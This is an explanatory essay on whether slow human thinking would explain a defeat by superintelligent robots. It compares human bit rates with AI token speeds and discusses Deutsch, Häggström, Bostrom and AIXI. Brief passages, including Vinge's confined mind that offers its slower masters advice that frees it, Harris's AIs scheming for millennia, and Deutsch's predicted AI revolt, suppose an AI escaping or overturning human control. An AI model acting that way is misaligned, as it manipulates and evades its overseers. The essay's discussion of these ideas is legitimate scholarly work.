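# Would humans lose to an army of superintelligent robots because they think too slowly?

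## The question, and what processing speed means

Processing speed is how quickly a mind or machine turns information into a decision. It is important in arguments about superintelligence, an artificial mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy and science. Computers already multiply numbers billions of times faster than people do, so it is natural to imagine superintelligent robots having a similar advantage in war, planning a week of operations before a human commander has finished reading the first report.

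One philosophical view gives speed an even larger role. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds can in principle understand and explain anything that any other mind can, a thesis called universality. On that view, a thinking machine could differ from a person only in speed and memory. If such machines beat humans in a war, slow human thinking would have to be much of the reason.

Two claims are easy to confuse. The explanation claim is that humans would lose to superintelligent robots because humans process information too slowly. The sufficiency claim is that a side with unlimited processing speed would win a war through that advantage alone.

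Slow thinking can explain a loss even if fast thinking isn't enough to win, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a chess player reaches a winning position, runs short of time and blunders it away. Slow thinking explains the loss, but fast thinking isn't always enough to win, because a player with only a king left cannot force checkmate, however quickly that player calculates. Now suppose a machine with unlimited speed could follow every line of play to its end and would beat any human from the normal starting position. A human gives this machine a queen's head start and loses. The machine's speed would have been enough to win without the head start, but the human, being a queen down, would probably have lost even to an opponent who thought no faster.

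So the claims need different tests. The test of the explanation claim is whether the humans still lose when the robots have no speed advantage. The test of the sufficiency claim is whether one side wins when its only advantage is speed.

### Kinds of speed

"Fast" can mean several things. One is low latency, where latency is the delay between an input and the response to it, such as the time of about a quarter of a second between a light coming on and a finger pressing a button. An army has latency too. Its decision cycle consists of sensing, deciding, passing on orders and acting, and most of the delay may occur outside anyone's head.

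Throughput is the amount of information a system handles per second, whether in one stream or many. A supermarket that opens twenty tills instead of one raises its throughput because it can serve twenty times as many customers an hour, but its latency stays the same because each basket takes as long to scan as before.

Serial speed is how fast one mind completes a chain of thought in which each step needs the one before, such as a long proof or a plan whose third move depends on how the second turns out. Adding more minds doesn't increase serial speed, so the number of minds working in parallel has to be counted separately. A million robots thinking at a human pace would have a million times the throughput of one person but the same serial speed. They could watch a million streets at once, but they couldn't finish a single long chain of reasoning any sooner than one person, except where it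 can be split into parts.

Memory, the ability to store and retrieve information, is also separate from speed. A robot that thought at a human pace but recalled every map and manual perfectly would have a real advantage over a human officer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten cognitive faculties, which include memory but not speed. It treats speed as partly cognitive, since a better strategy gets to an answer sooner, but speed also depends on hardware and on the network, so the framework would measure it alongside every faculty. It still treats speed as important, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth much more than one that takes six hours over the same fix.

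Their remark about strategy complicates the explanation claim. If one mind reaches an answer sooner because it used a better strategy, the measured difference will be in speed even though the cause was skill. Nick Bostrom tries to separate the two by distinguishing a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which thinks better and not merely faster.

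### How fast people are

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical spikes. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averages only a few spikes per second. The figure of 200 per second that often appears in comparisons with computers is a peak rate. A simple reaction to a light takes roughly a quarter of a second, which includes the time the signal needs to travel along nerves and set muscles moving.

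People take longer to react when they have to choose between responses. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to respond to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman repeated the experiment, measuring the choices in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two lamps is one bit, among four lamps two bits, and among eight lamps three. People gained information at a constant rate of about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the options added about a fifth of a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes that it is counterintuitive for the rate of processing to stay the same when harder choices take longer.

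The best-known figure for human speed generalises this kind of measurement. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, start from how unpredictable a person's next second of action is. The measure of unpredictability is the entropy

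H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of each possible action a. Taken alone this number is useless, because it grows without limit as the observer measures finer and finer twitches. A specific task cures the problem. It settles which differences between actions count, and lets the observer subtract the noise:

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

Here C is the whole context, including the task and everything the person has done so far, and H(A|C) is the unpredictability that remains once C is known. It is zero when the person makes no mistakes.

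Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An expert types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Each keystroke carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. That gives a rate of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore small differences in the force and timing of keystrokes because these don't change the text. Expert typists slow down drastically when they copy random letters, which gives some support to the low estimate for English. Meister explained the figure more simply to The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce something like 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. A choice among 1,000 possibilities carries about 10 bits.

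Perhaps the fingers are to blame? To check, Zheng and Meister turned to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube, then covers the eyes and turns the faces from memory, so looking and moving happen at separate times. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which makes 65 bits to take in. One record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement involved. The other measurements that they collected fall in the same region, with a few higher:

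| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfold solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
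| Recognising objects in a half-second flash | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The rates in the bottom rows are three to five times the headline figure of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower. A factor of four hardly matters next to the gap that interests them, which is between behaviour and the senses. A cone cell in the human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly a hundred million times the rate of behaviour, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

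Much of the gap arises because sensory processing is parallel while deliberate thought is serial. The retina sends out a million signals at once, each the result of a local computation on the image. Deliberate thought follows one strand at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, and a person who faces two tasks together has to finish the first before starting the second. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would shrink a good deal if a person could run a thousand such strands side by side, each at the same 10 bits per second. That would increase throughput without increasing serial speed, and an army of robots could achieve the same increase through numbers alone.

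### What the 10 bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate misses much of what a nervous system does. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all need a stream of signals that never becomes a conscious choice. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including these signals would make the bit rate "vastly higher". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski followed up in 2025 with a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

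Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a reading that fits both sides. A skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to run. Each turn also requires fast, finely timed finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch. These don't add to the 10 bits because they carry out a choice the solver has already made. On this account, the figure measures how quickly people update their goals and choices, while the body, the spinal cord and long practice supply the detailed control of movement.

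An infantry soldier running across rubble relies at every step on the processing the estimate leaves out, which robot builders find hard to match. An officer deciding whether to pull back relies on the processing it counts. The estimate therefore supports the idea that human decisions are slow, but not that human bodies are badly controlled. A separate estimate of the deciding part is even lower. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From people's accuracy, they inferred that the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind handle about 3 to 4 bits per second.

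Bits per second is also a misleading measure of thinking. A chess player in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes on the choice produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second. The typist's rate is about a thousand times higher, but the typist isn't thinking more deeply. The measure counts the choices people make but leaves out the thinking behind them. This matters a lot in war, because an order to retreat contains very few bits, however much thought went into it.

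Zheng and Meister doubt that people could speed themselves up with implants. They predict that even a person with a high-capacity brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest using a telephone instead. Jiang is a little more open to the idea, since implants can bring real gains by bypassing damaged nerves or saving the effort of movement, and whether the brain holds a faster inner stream of plans is still an empirical question. But Jiang expects the gains to shrink as interfaces grow, because the user still has to form and confirm each goal.

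### How fast machines are in late 2026

The most useful measure of speed for current AI is the number of tokens per second a language model produces within a single answer. A token is the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. Each token depends on those before it, so this rate measures serial speed. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models, at 54 tokens per second. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 40 words per second, roughly twenty times as fast as an expert typist.

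Its latency, however, is high. Even at its low-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. A person can press a button in response to a light in about a tenth of that time. The model is doing something far harder than pressing a button, but in combat an answer that begins after two and a half seconds is sometimes too late, however quickly the rest follows.

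Much faster models exist. In November 2026, *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, from the comparison site LLMBase, listed a model from Celeris at 743 tokens per second and Meta's Muse Ember at 336. Muse Ember scores 36 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Faster models are often lower in quality, though special hardware can reduce this tradeoff. Willison (2025), in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, relayed the announcement of a programming model with coding performance close to the best at the time. It ran on Cerebras chips at up to 950 tokens per second, 13 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

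A model that writes forty words a second can still spend most of an hour on one task, because the task involves a long chain of steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of the delays involved. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Robots divide the labour somewhat as Jiang says people do. In February 2025 the company Figure described Helix, a control system for humanoid robots. In Helix, a large model interprets the scene and the instructions, updating seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network uses its output to send commands to the body 200 times a second. The reflexes in such a machine are far faster than any human reaction, but its interpretation of the scene updates only about every tenth of a second. That is two or three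 times as fast as a person's, nowhere near a million times.

### Why clock speed misleads

The claim that machines think millions of times faster than humans comes from another comparison, between computer chips and neurons. A chip runs at around 2 gigahertz, which means its internal clock ticks two billion times per second. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second. Dividing the first rate by the second makes the machine seem to think ten million times faster.

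A tick is not a thought, however. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through what happens between one token and the next. On Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, merely fetching data from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. The basic operation of a language model is to multiply two large tables of numbers, and the chip cannot finish even the smallest such multiplication in less than about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large model has perhaps 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. So:

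200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token,

or 50 tokens per second. At the A100's 1.41 gigahertz, those 20 milliseconds contain about 28 million ticks. A neuron at its peak rate would fire four times in the same interval. Nearly the whole of the ten-million-fold lead has gone into producing one piece of a word.

The same chip can serve many users within those 20 milliseconds, like the supermarket with more tills, so its throughput is far higher than 50 tokens per second. The post also argues that today's models do not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. It estimates the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

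That last step is less certain than the rest, because estimates of the brain's computing power are rough and nobody knows how to run a language model on a brain. The arithmetic about chips still holds for general-purpose hardware, and it predicts almost exactly the 54 tokens per second of GPT-6 Astra. The 950 tokens per second on Cerebras chips show that the 20-millisecond figure depends on how the hardware is built and shared, and is not a physical limit.

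Defenders of the clock comparison reply that it is a guide to what physics permits, whatever today's software does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case with a deliberately large allowance for waste. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by its figures, fire about a hundred times. If imitating a single spike took 1,000 switches, one after another, a machine could still imitate 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron needs for one. This argument covers only the passing on of a spike. Nobody has settled how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, although *How smart could a superintelligence get?* says it would be surprising if that took well over a thousand steps in series.

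An engineer who works on AI chips offered a more concrete version in the discussion under the LessWrong post. Every connection in the network would have its own circuit, so that all of them could operate at once. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100 chip and run one to two million times faster than the brain. Another participant pointed out that the speed of light would limit larger chips. A chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits, roughly the number of connections in a brain, would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal can cross a kilometre only about 300,000 times a second. If the whole chip had to stay synchronized, it would be only about 300 times faster than the brain.

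The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of smaller chips could each run on their own clock and pass results along by optical fibre, like stations on an assembly line. This meets only half of the objection, because distance would still limit serial speed even where it no longer limited throughput. An assembly line turns out more cars per hour, but each car still has to travel its whole length, as would a thought in which each step depends on the result of the last. The engineer also conceded that such a machine makes little economic sense at present, since slower hardware shared by many users earns far more for the same silicon.

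So 10,000 times human speed is a defensible guess at what hardware might one day allow, and a million times is a more speculative one. Words per second is a crude measure of thinking speed, but by that measure GPT-6 Astra, at twenty times the typist's pace, gets through a typist's year of output in about 18 days. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human would experience a subjective year in about 53 minutes. At a million times human speed, a subjective year would take about 32 seconds, and the quarter of a second a person needs to react to a light would feel like nearly three days.

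## Whether better thinking is only faster thinking

David Deutsch's case that there can be no superhuman minds takes up barely a paragraph of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), his book on how knowledge grows, but it draws on most of the chapters before it. With a few gaps filled in from his later interviews, it goes like this:

1. Brains are universal computers. With enough time and memory, a brain can run any program that any other computer can run.
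2. Humans are universal explainers. They can create and understand any explanation that any other mind can.
3. The only limits that a brain's hardware places on thought are therefore limits of speed and memory.
4. People can use technology to increase both, up to the level of any rival.
5. So humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

Deutsch defended the steps about hardware in January 2022, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch*. Some kinds of thought might need special hardware, but on Deutsch's view that hardware would be just another computer, and a surgeon could in principle implant one. His example is love. He imagines that one part of the brain does the loving and that some people are born without it. That part would affect the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and altering the concentrations of chemicals. A device that worked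 out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and nobody could tell the difference.

Deutsch's claim about explanations is bolder. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum mechanics is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers in the book that if computers can make up for what our brains lack, then we lack only speed and memory. If nothing can, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

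The second half of that argument is hasty. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum mechanics, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't explain anything, whereas humans crossed a threshold when they began to explain things, and that there is no further threshold. He may be right, but if there were one, humans who hadn't crossed it would have trouble noticing it.

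### Häggström's robots and Carlsen's chess

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks the conclusion is plainly false. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), his book on the risks of new technology, he grants Deutsch's theory of universality for the sake of argument. People today still have plenty of cognitive and other shortcomings, he writes, so the theory doesn't rule out robots that could exterminate humanity and take over the world. That difference in military power would surely be an important inequality between humans and AIs.

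The argument resumed in the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), when an anonymous reader asked what was wrong with Deutsch's view. Häggström answered that if being universal explainers protected people from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation. The reader replied that this wasn't Deutsch's argument and declined to defend it.

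The reader was right about Deutsch. In an interview with Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch said there is no guarantee that civilisation or the human species will survive. He called humans and AIs equally dangerous, and predicted a slave revolt if people built AIs and shackled them. He repeated the prediction in December 2023, in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, and called such a revolt the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe. His worry implies that he doesn't think universality is enough to win a war.

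The reader also complained that Häggström's book had cut something important from the passage it quoted. In the missing sentences, Deutsch says that further automation could let the existing kind of human thinking run faster and with more working memory. So he allows for a difference in speed. He denies only that artificial scientists and philosophers will ever use concepts that humans are inherently unable to understand.

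But Häggström is right about the wording. Someone who could have understood the robots' battle plan with more time would still be killed. If "every important sense" doesn't cover that case, the phrase is much too strong. Deutsch's premises support a narrower equality, in which each side can eventually understand whatever the other can.

### How slow thinking gets the blame

The explanation claim comes from that "eventually". If universality is true and humans could still lose to robots, the loss can't be because the robots' plans are beyond human understanding. Humans must have failed to think of those plans, or of good answers to them, in time. If the two kinds of mind differ only in speed and memory, slow thinking must explain much of the loss. This explanation is attractive because it makes Häggström's view of the war compatible with Deutsch's view of minds.

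But it leaves out knowledge. Deutsch himself told Harris that AIs could differ from people in the quality of their knowledge, as well as in speed and memory. Knowledge can decide a war even when both sides think equally fast. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, both armies consisted of universal explainers who presumably thought at the same speed, but the Anglo-Egyptian army had machine guns and modern artillery. It killed around 12,000 of the Mahdist soldiers who attacked it and lost about 50 of its own.

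A defender of the explanation claim could answer that knowledge comes from thinking, so the side that thinks faster will soon know more. That is often true, but robots might also begin with more knowledge, because their makers can copy everything one machine has learnt into the next, while every human officer has to learn from scratch. The humans would then be at a disadvantage because people can't copy knowledge from brain to brain, which has more to do with how brains store knowledge than with how fast they run. Robots might also have advantages in numbers or armour that have nothing to do with thinking.

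### What a brain can compute, and when

The premise that brains are universal computers is the safest of the four, with one small correction: a real brain has a finite memory, so it needs paper or something like it to be universal. But we can infer very little about war from this premise, because being able to compute something doesn't determine how long it takes. Deutsch himself makes this exception. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve.

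A person with a pencil could do by hand every calculation a language model does. To produce one token, which is a piece of a word, a model with 175 billion connections performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per connection, or 350 billion operations. At ten seconds per operation, with no breaks, the person would need about 110,000 years to produce the same token.

The person could do all that arithmetic without understanding any of it, because following a program's rules is different from understanding why they work. A clerk who carried out every step of a general's reasoning in a code the clerk couldn't read would arrive at the general's orders without learning any strategy. So even if a brain can run every program, it doesn't follow that its owner can understand every explanation. Deutsch needs a separate argument for the second claim, and his main one is his reply to Rees.

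In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch stressed that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language but has almost no built-in knowledge. He said the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

Patel pressed Deutsch on whether all people are universal explainers. In a national survey, between 21 and 24 percent of American adults fell into the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but they might first need to learn much of the culture that quantum computing belongs to. He compared them to his acquaintance Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Patel found it simpler to suppose that some people's brains work less well. He pointed to identical twins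 raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that adoptive parents might treat such twins alike because of some trait nobody has thought to measure.

It hardly matters to the explanation claim whether Deutsch or Patel is right. If Deutsch is right, people can go a whole lifetime without reaching an idea that their brains could easily hold, because they lack the interest, the background or the right question, and faster neurons alone supply none of these. If Patel is right, human minds already differ in quality. Deutsch has since put even more weight on what people choose to think about, saying in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A commander who has chosen the wrong problem will still reach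 the wrong answer when thinking a thousand times faster.

### A thousand people or one fast one

The anonymous reader also sent Häggström a passage from the website of Elliot Temple, a writer who commented on drafts of *The Beginning of Infinity*. It says that an AI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain would be "very roughly" as good as 1,000 people working on the same thing. This makes superintelligence sound manageable, since the world already has eight billion people and a thousand more would not seem threatening.

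The comparison holds only for work that people can divide up. Suppose a piece of planning would take one person 1,000 days, and 100 of those days are a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A mind running 1,000 times faster finishes the whole job in a day. A thousand people can share the other 900 days of work and finish it in about 22 hours, but the chain still takes them 100 days. Even if coordination takes no time, they need nearly 101 days in total, about 100 times as long as the fast mind.

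The thousand people would do better on other jobs, because they can make a thousand separate guesses and one person's blind spot needn't ruin the project. The fast mind might spend its entire day, which it would experience as nearly three years, on one bad idea.

"1,000 times as powerful" could also mean two different things. A chip that performs 1,000 times as many operations per second might run one mind 1,000 times faster, which is a gain in serial speed, or run 1,000 minds at the ordinary pace, which is a gain in throughput. Temple's comparison describes throughput quite well, but Harris's worry is about serial speed.

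### Whether people could catch up in time

Harris imagined AIs as teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents but no better. Every week that the parents leave them alone, they get 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch replied that before they have done 20,000 years of thinking they will have done just one, and at that point they would like to take us along. He also expects that before anyone can build minds that race ahead of humanity in minutes, there will be technology that lets minds do so over years, and that people will be able to use it too, as an add-on to the brain.

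Counting backwards like this makes the gap look easier to close than it is. If the teenagers already run at a million times human speed, they complete their first year 32 seconds into the week, before humans could arrange an operation to get the add-ons. Deutsch's reply works only if the machines speed up gradually, over years, and the add-ons keep pace.

Harris doubted that they would. He said it may be easier to build a superhuman AI than to understand the brain's own code well enough to connect anything to it. Deutsch thought this a bit implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. Harris then asked whether Deutsch was relying on a deep principle or only on what he expected people to do. Deutsch replied that, as a matter of principle, it must be possible to cross any gap between minds. He said only that people can come through the arrival of AI safely "if we play our cards right",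 and he found it plausible that we will and also plausible that we won't.

The premise about augmentation falls on both sides of this line. Perhaps people must always be able to match any machine's speed eventually, but an army that gets its implants in 2060 would have to fight a war in 2050 without them.

The implants may not do enough even if they arrive in time. If Zheng and Meister are right, the limit of about 10 bits per second would apply even to someone with an implant. An implant with a mind of its own could think faster, but if its owner kept the final say, the pair would still decide at human speed. An implant running at a million times human speed would wait nearly three subjective days for each of its owner's quarter-second reactions. If it acted alone instead, the soldier would be more or less a robot, with the human making none of the decisions.

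To match the robots fully, people would have to replace the parts of the brain that do the slow thinking. Deutsch might not mind this, since he counts AIs as people. But the war would then be between two armies of fast minds, and anyone who had refused the replacement would still think slowly.

Patel also objected to the idea that people could easily expand their speed and memory, and interviewers have kept returning to it. Reuben Adams found Deutsch's views on AI risk puzzling and invited him on to his podcast, *What The Bot with Reuben Adams*, in February 2026. Four minutes into their conversation, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, they turn to whether faster AIs could outcompete us. They then spend nine minutes on whether augmented humans would keep up and ten on whether creativity can be sped up at all. Adams introduces Deutsch as believing that AIs with general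 intelligence will pose no greater risk than humans, so his position had not changed much since 2016.

If faster hardware doesn't produce new ideas any sooner, the robots have less of an advantage than Harris feared. But implants would also help people less, and slow thinking would be a poorer explanation of a human defeat.

### A dog at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that helped popularize the idea of superintelligence, the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He thought even the weak kind could be dangerous. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you could surely come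 up with helpful advice for them that also happened to set you free.

Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 years, and no human mind has had to stay sane for even a hundredth of that. Anyone who treats a speed superintelligence as a person who thinks faster has to assume that this problem can be solved.

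To show that speed alone isn't enough for better thinking, Vinge asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. Even a thousand years of a dog's life seems very unlikely to add up to a single human insight. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

Deutsch could accept all of this. He told Patel that animals owe their abilities to extremely sophisticated programs supplied by their genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit can dodge trees it has never seen before, better than robots could at the time, but it can't tell a story about the chase. He guessed that an ape's brain has room for a human mind, if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons needed to install one. So for Deutsch the fast dog fails because it has the wrong program, and Vinge made much the same point in his remark about rewiring. They disagree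 about whether any program could surpass the human mind as the human mind surpasses the dog's.

We can see that speed and quality differ without settling that question. Two universal computers with the same clock speed can differ by a factor of millions in how much they get done. Suppose both have to alphabetize a billion names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. The other sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁰. The second computer finishes about 17 million times sooner on identical hardware. Each can eventually do anything the other can, but for most purposes the second is better at sorting.

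As a young physicist, Deutsch spent many months on a small algorithm for a quantum computer, a machine that then existed only in theory. He told Harris that when he began to describe the work to the physicist Richard Feynman, Feynman told him to stop, rushed to the blackboard and produced the algorithm himself. Deutsch roughly estimated that Feynman had repeated a few months of work, although he couldn't be sure how much his own few words had given away. Feynman was far faster, but his neurons can't have been, so he must have had better ways of getting to the answer.

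Deutsch would call these better ways knowledge, and would add that other people can learn them. Nick Bostrom would call them quality. Their disagreement is partly about words, but the part about learning is real. Anyone could acquire Feynman's advantage with enough study if it lay in ideas he could write down, but if it lay in how his brain was built, a slower physicist might read everything he wrote and still not be able to do what he did.

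### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom adds a third form, collective superintelligence, to the speed and quality forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, summarises all three. A speed superintelligence would find the outside world so slow that it might prefer to have a very small body or to live in a simulation. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is especially good at jobs that can be split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Temple's thousand people would be a small step towards this form. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the quality form as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

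Bostrom then separates each form's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach covers what a mind can do as it is. Indirect reach also includes what it could do with the help of things it built. He argues that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. A fast mind could do the research needed to design a better one, and a better mind could design faster hardware. Humans have the same indirect reach too, he says, if they can eventually build any kind of superintelligence.

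Bostrom's view is surprisingly close to universality, since he and Deutsch both think that the differences between minds shrink if everyone has long enough to work. But an army fights with its direct reach, plus whatever it has already built, and Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ a lot in direct reach. Speed is best for long chains of steps, and numbers are best for work that divides easily. He ranks quality highest overall because such a mind could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two, though he admits that the sense in which it ranks first is vague.

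He can't give a clear example of such a problem, because a human reader would have to understand it. He has to rely mainly on the comparison with animals, which Deutsch rejects. So the evidence for quality as a separate kind of superiority is much stronger for differences of method, as in sorting, than for ideas that humans could never grasp, but differences of method are enough to lose a war.

### What unlimited speed would do

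Speed can fully substitute for quality of thinking when speed and memory are unlimited. In chess, for example, a computer could first label every position in which the game is over as a win, a loss or a draw for the side to move. It would then work backwards, labeling a position a win if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. When it could add no more labels, it would call the remaining positions draws. A player using the finished list would never make a mistake, even with no feeling for chess.

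Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that labelled 10¹⁸ of them every second would take about 16 billion billion years, or roughly a billion times the age of the universe. Pinker similarly said in Walker's dialogue that chess has more possible states than even the most powerful computer could ever consider.

With unlimited speed, a chess player's method wouldn't matter, but a player who is only very fast falls far short of that. With about 35 legal moves to choose from, looking one half-move further ahead (a single move by one side) multiplies the work by 35. A player who checks every line and becomes a million times faster sees fewer than four half-moves further than before, or about two extra moves by each side. Skipping lines that can't affect the result might at best double that, to perhaps four extra moves by each side.

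Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the same idea from chess to the whole world in 2000. His AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in an environment whose rules it doesn't know. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum is over every computer program q that could be producing the agent's surroundings, given everything the agent has done and observed. A program of ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple explanations count the most. The r's are the rewards the agent would receive at each step, up to a final step m. As in the chess procedure, the alternating sums and maxima run through every possible future, averaging over what the world might do and picking the agent's best action each time, but here the agent also has to guess the rules.

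No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output, so "unlimited" here has to mean more than any finite speed. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each can run. The computation needed doubles with every bit added to the length limit. With a limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, there are some 10³⁰ programs to try before each action. At 10¹⁸ programs a second, choosing one action would take about 40,000 years, which is far too slow for a war.

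Even the ideal version has weaknesses. Somebody has to supply the rewards, so AIXI doesn't determine which goals are worth pursuing. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that its behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. An unlucky choice of language can make the agent assign such a high probability to disaster after any experiment that it never tries one. AIXI also learns only from what reaches its sensors. Deutsch made the related point in Walker's dialogue that an AI can't do its experiments instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks.

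### Whether a human would find the method

In one sense, we already know that a human mind with endless time would find methods like this, because people worked out how to solve chess by search, and Hutter wrote down AIXI, with ordinary brains in ordinary lifetimes. A dog wouldn't do either in a billion years. This contrast is good evidence for Deutsch's threshold. A person who knew these methods and had unlimited speed and memory wouldn't need genius, at least for problems like chess, where the rules are known and the method is guaranteed to work.

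Someone who didn't know the methods would be in a very different position, and Deutsch's account of history shows why. He told Harris that for most of the 50,000 to 200,000 years of our species' existence, people thought and suffered and wanted things, but almost nothing improved. Geologists can't tell the tools of one era from those of another 10,000 years later. These people were all universal explainers, but in his view they lacked a tradition of criticism, a culture that encourages people to look for mistakes in accepted ideas. If he is right, Harris's fast minds could do 20,000 years of thinking in a week and, without such a tradition, make almost no progress.

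A person with endless time might get around this by writing out every possible string of letters, shortest first, because the right method would eventually turn up. They would still need to recognise it, which is easy for a mathematical proof that can be checked line by line but very hard for a theory of how to win a war. When time is limited, writing faster helps little, because someone who writes a million times faster only gets through strings about four letters longer.

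The limiting case also makes slowness look like a better explanation than it is. With unlimited time to think, Häggström could play perfect chess, so in a sense he loses to Carlsen because he thinks too slowly. The same is true of anyone who loses a chess game they could have saved. But Carlsen hasn't searched 10⁴⁴ positions either, and his brain runs at about the same speed as Häggström's, so slowness can't explain the difference between them. It would explain why humans lose to robots only if the robots won by doing more of the same kind of thinking in the time available. One way to test this is to give the weaker player more time and see how much of the gap disappears.

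## Tests that separate speed from skill

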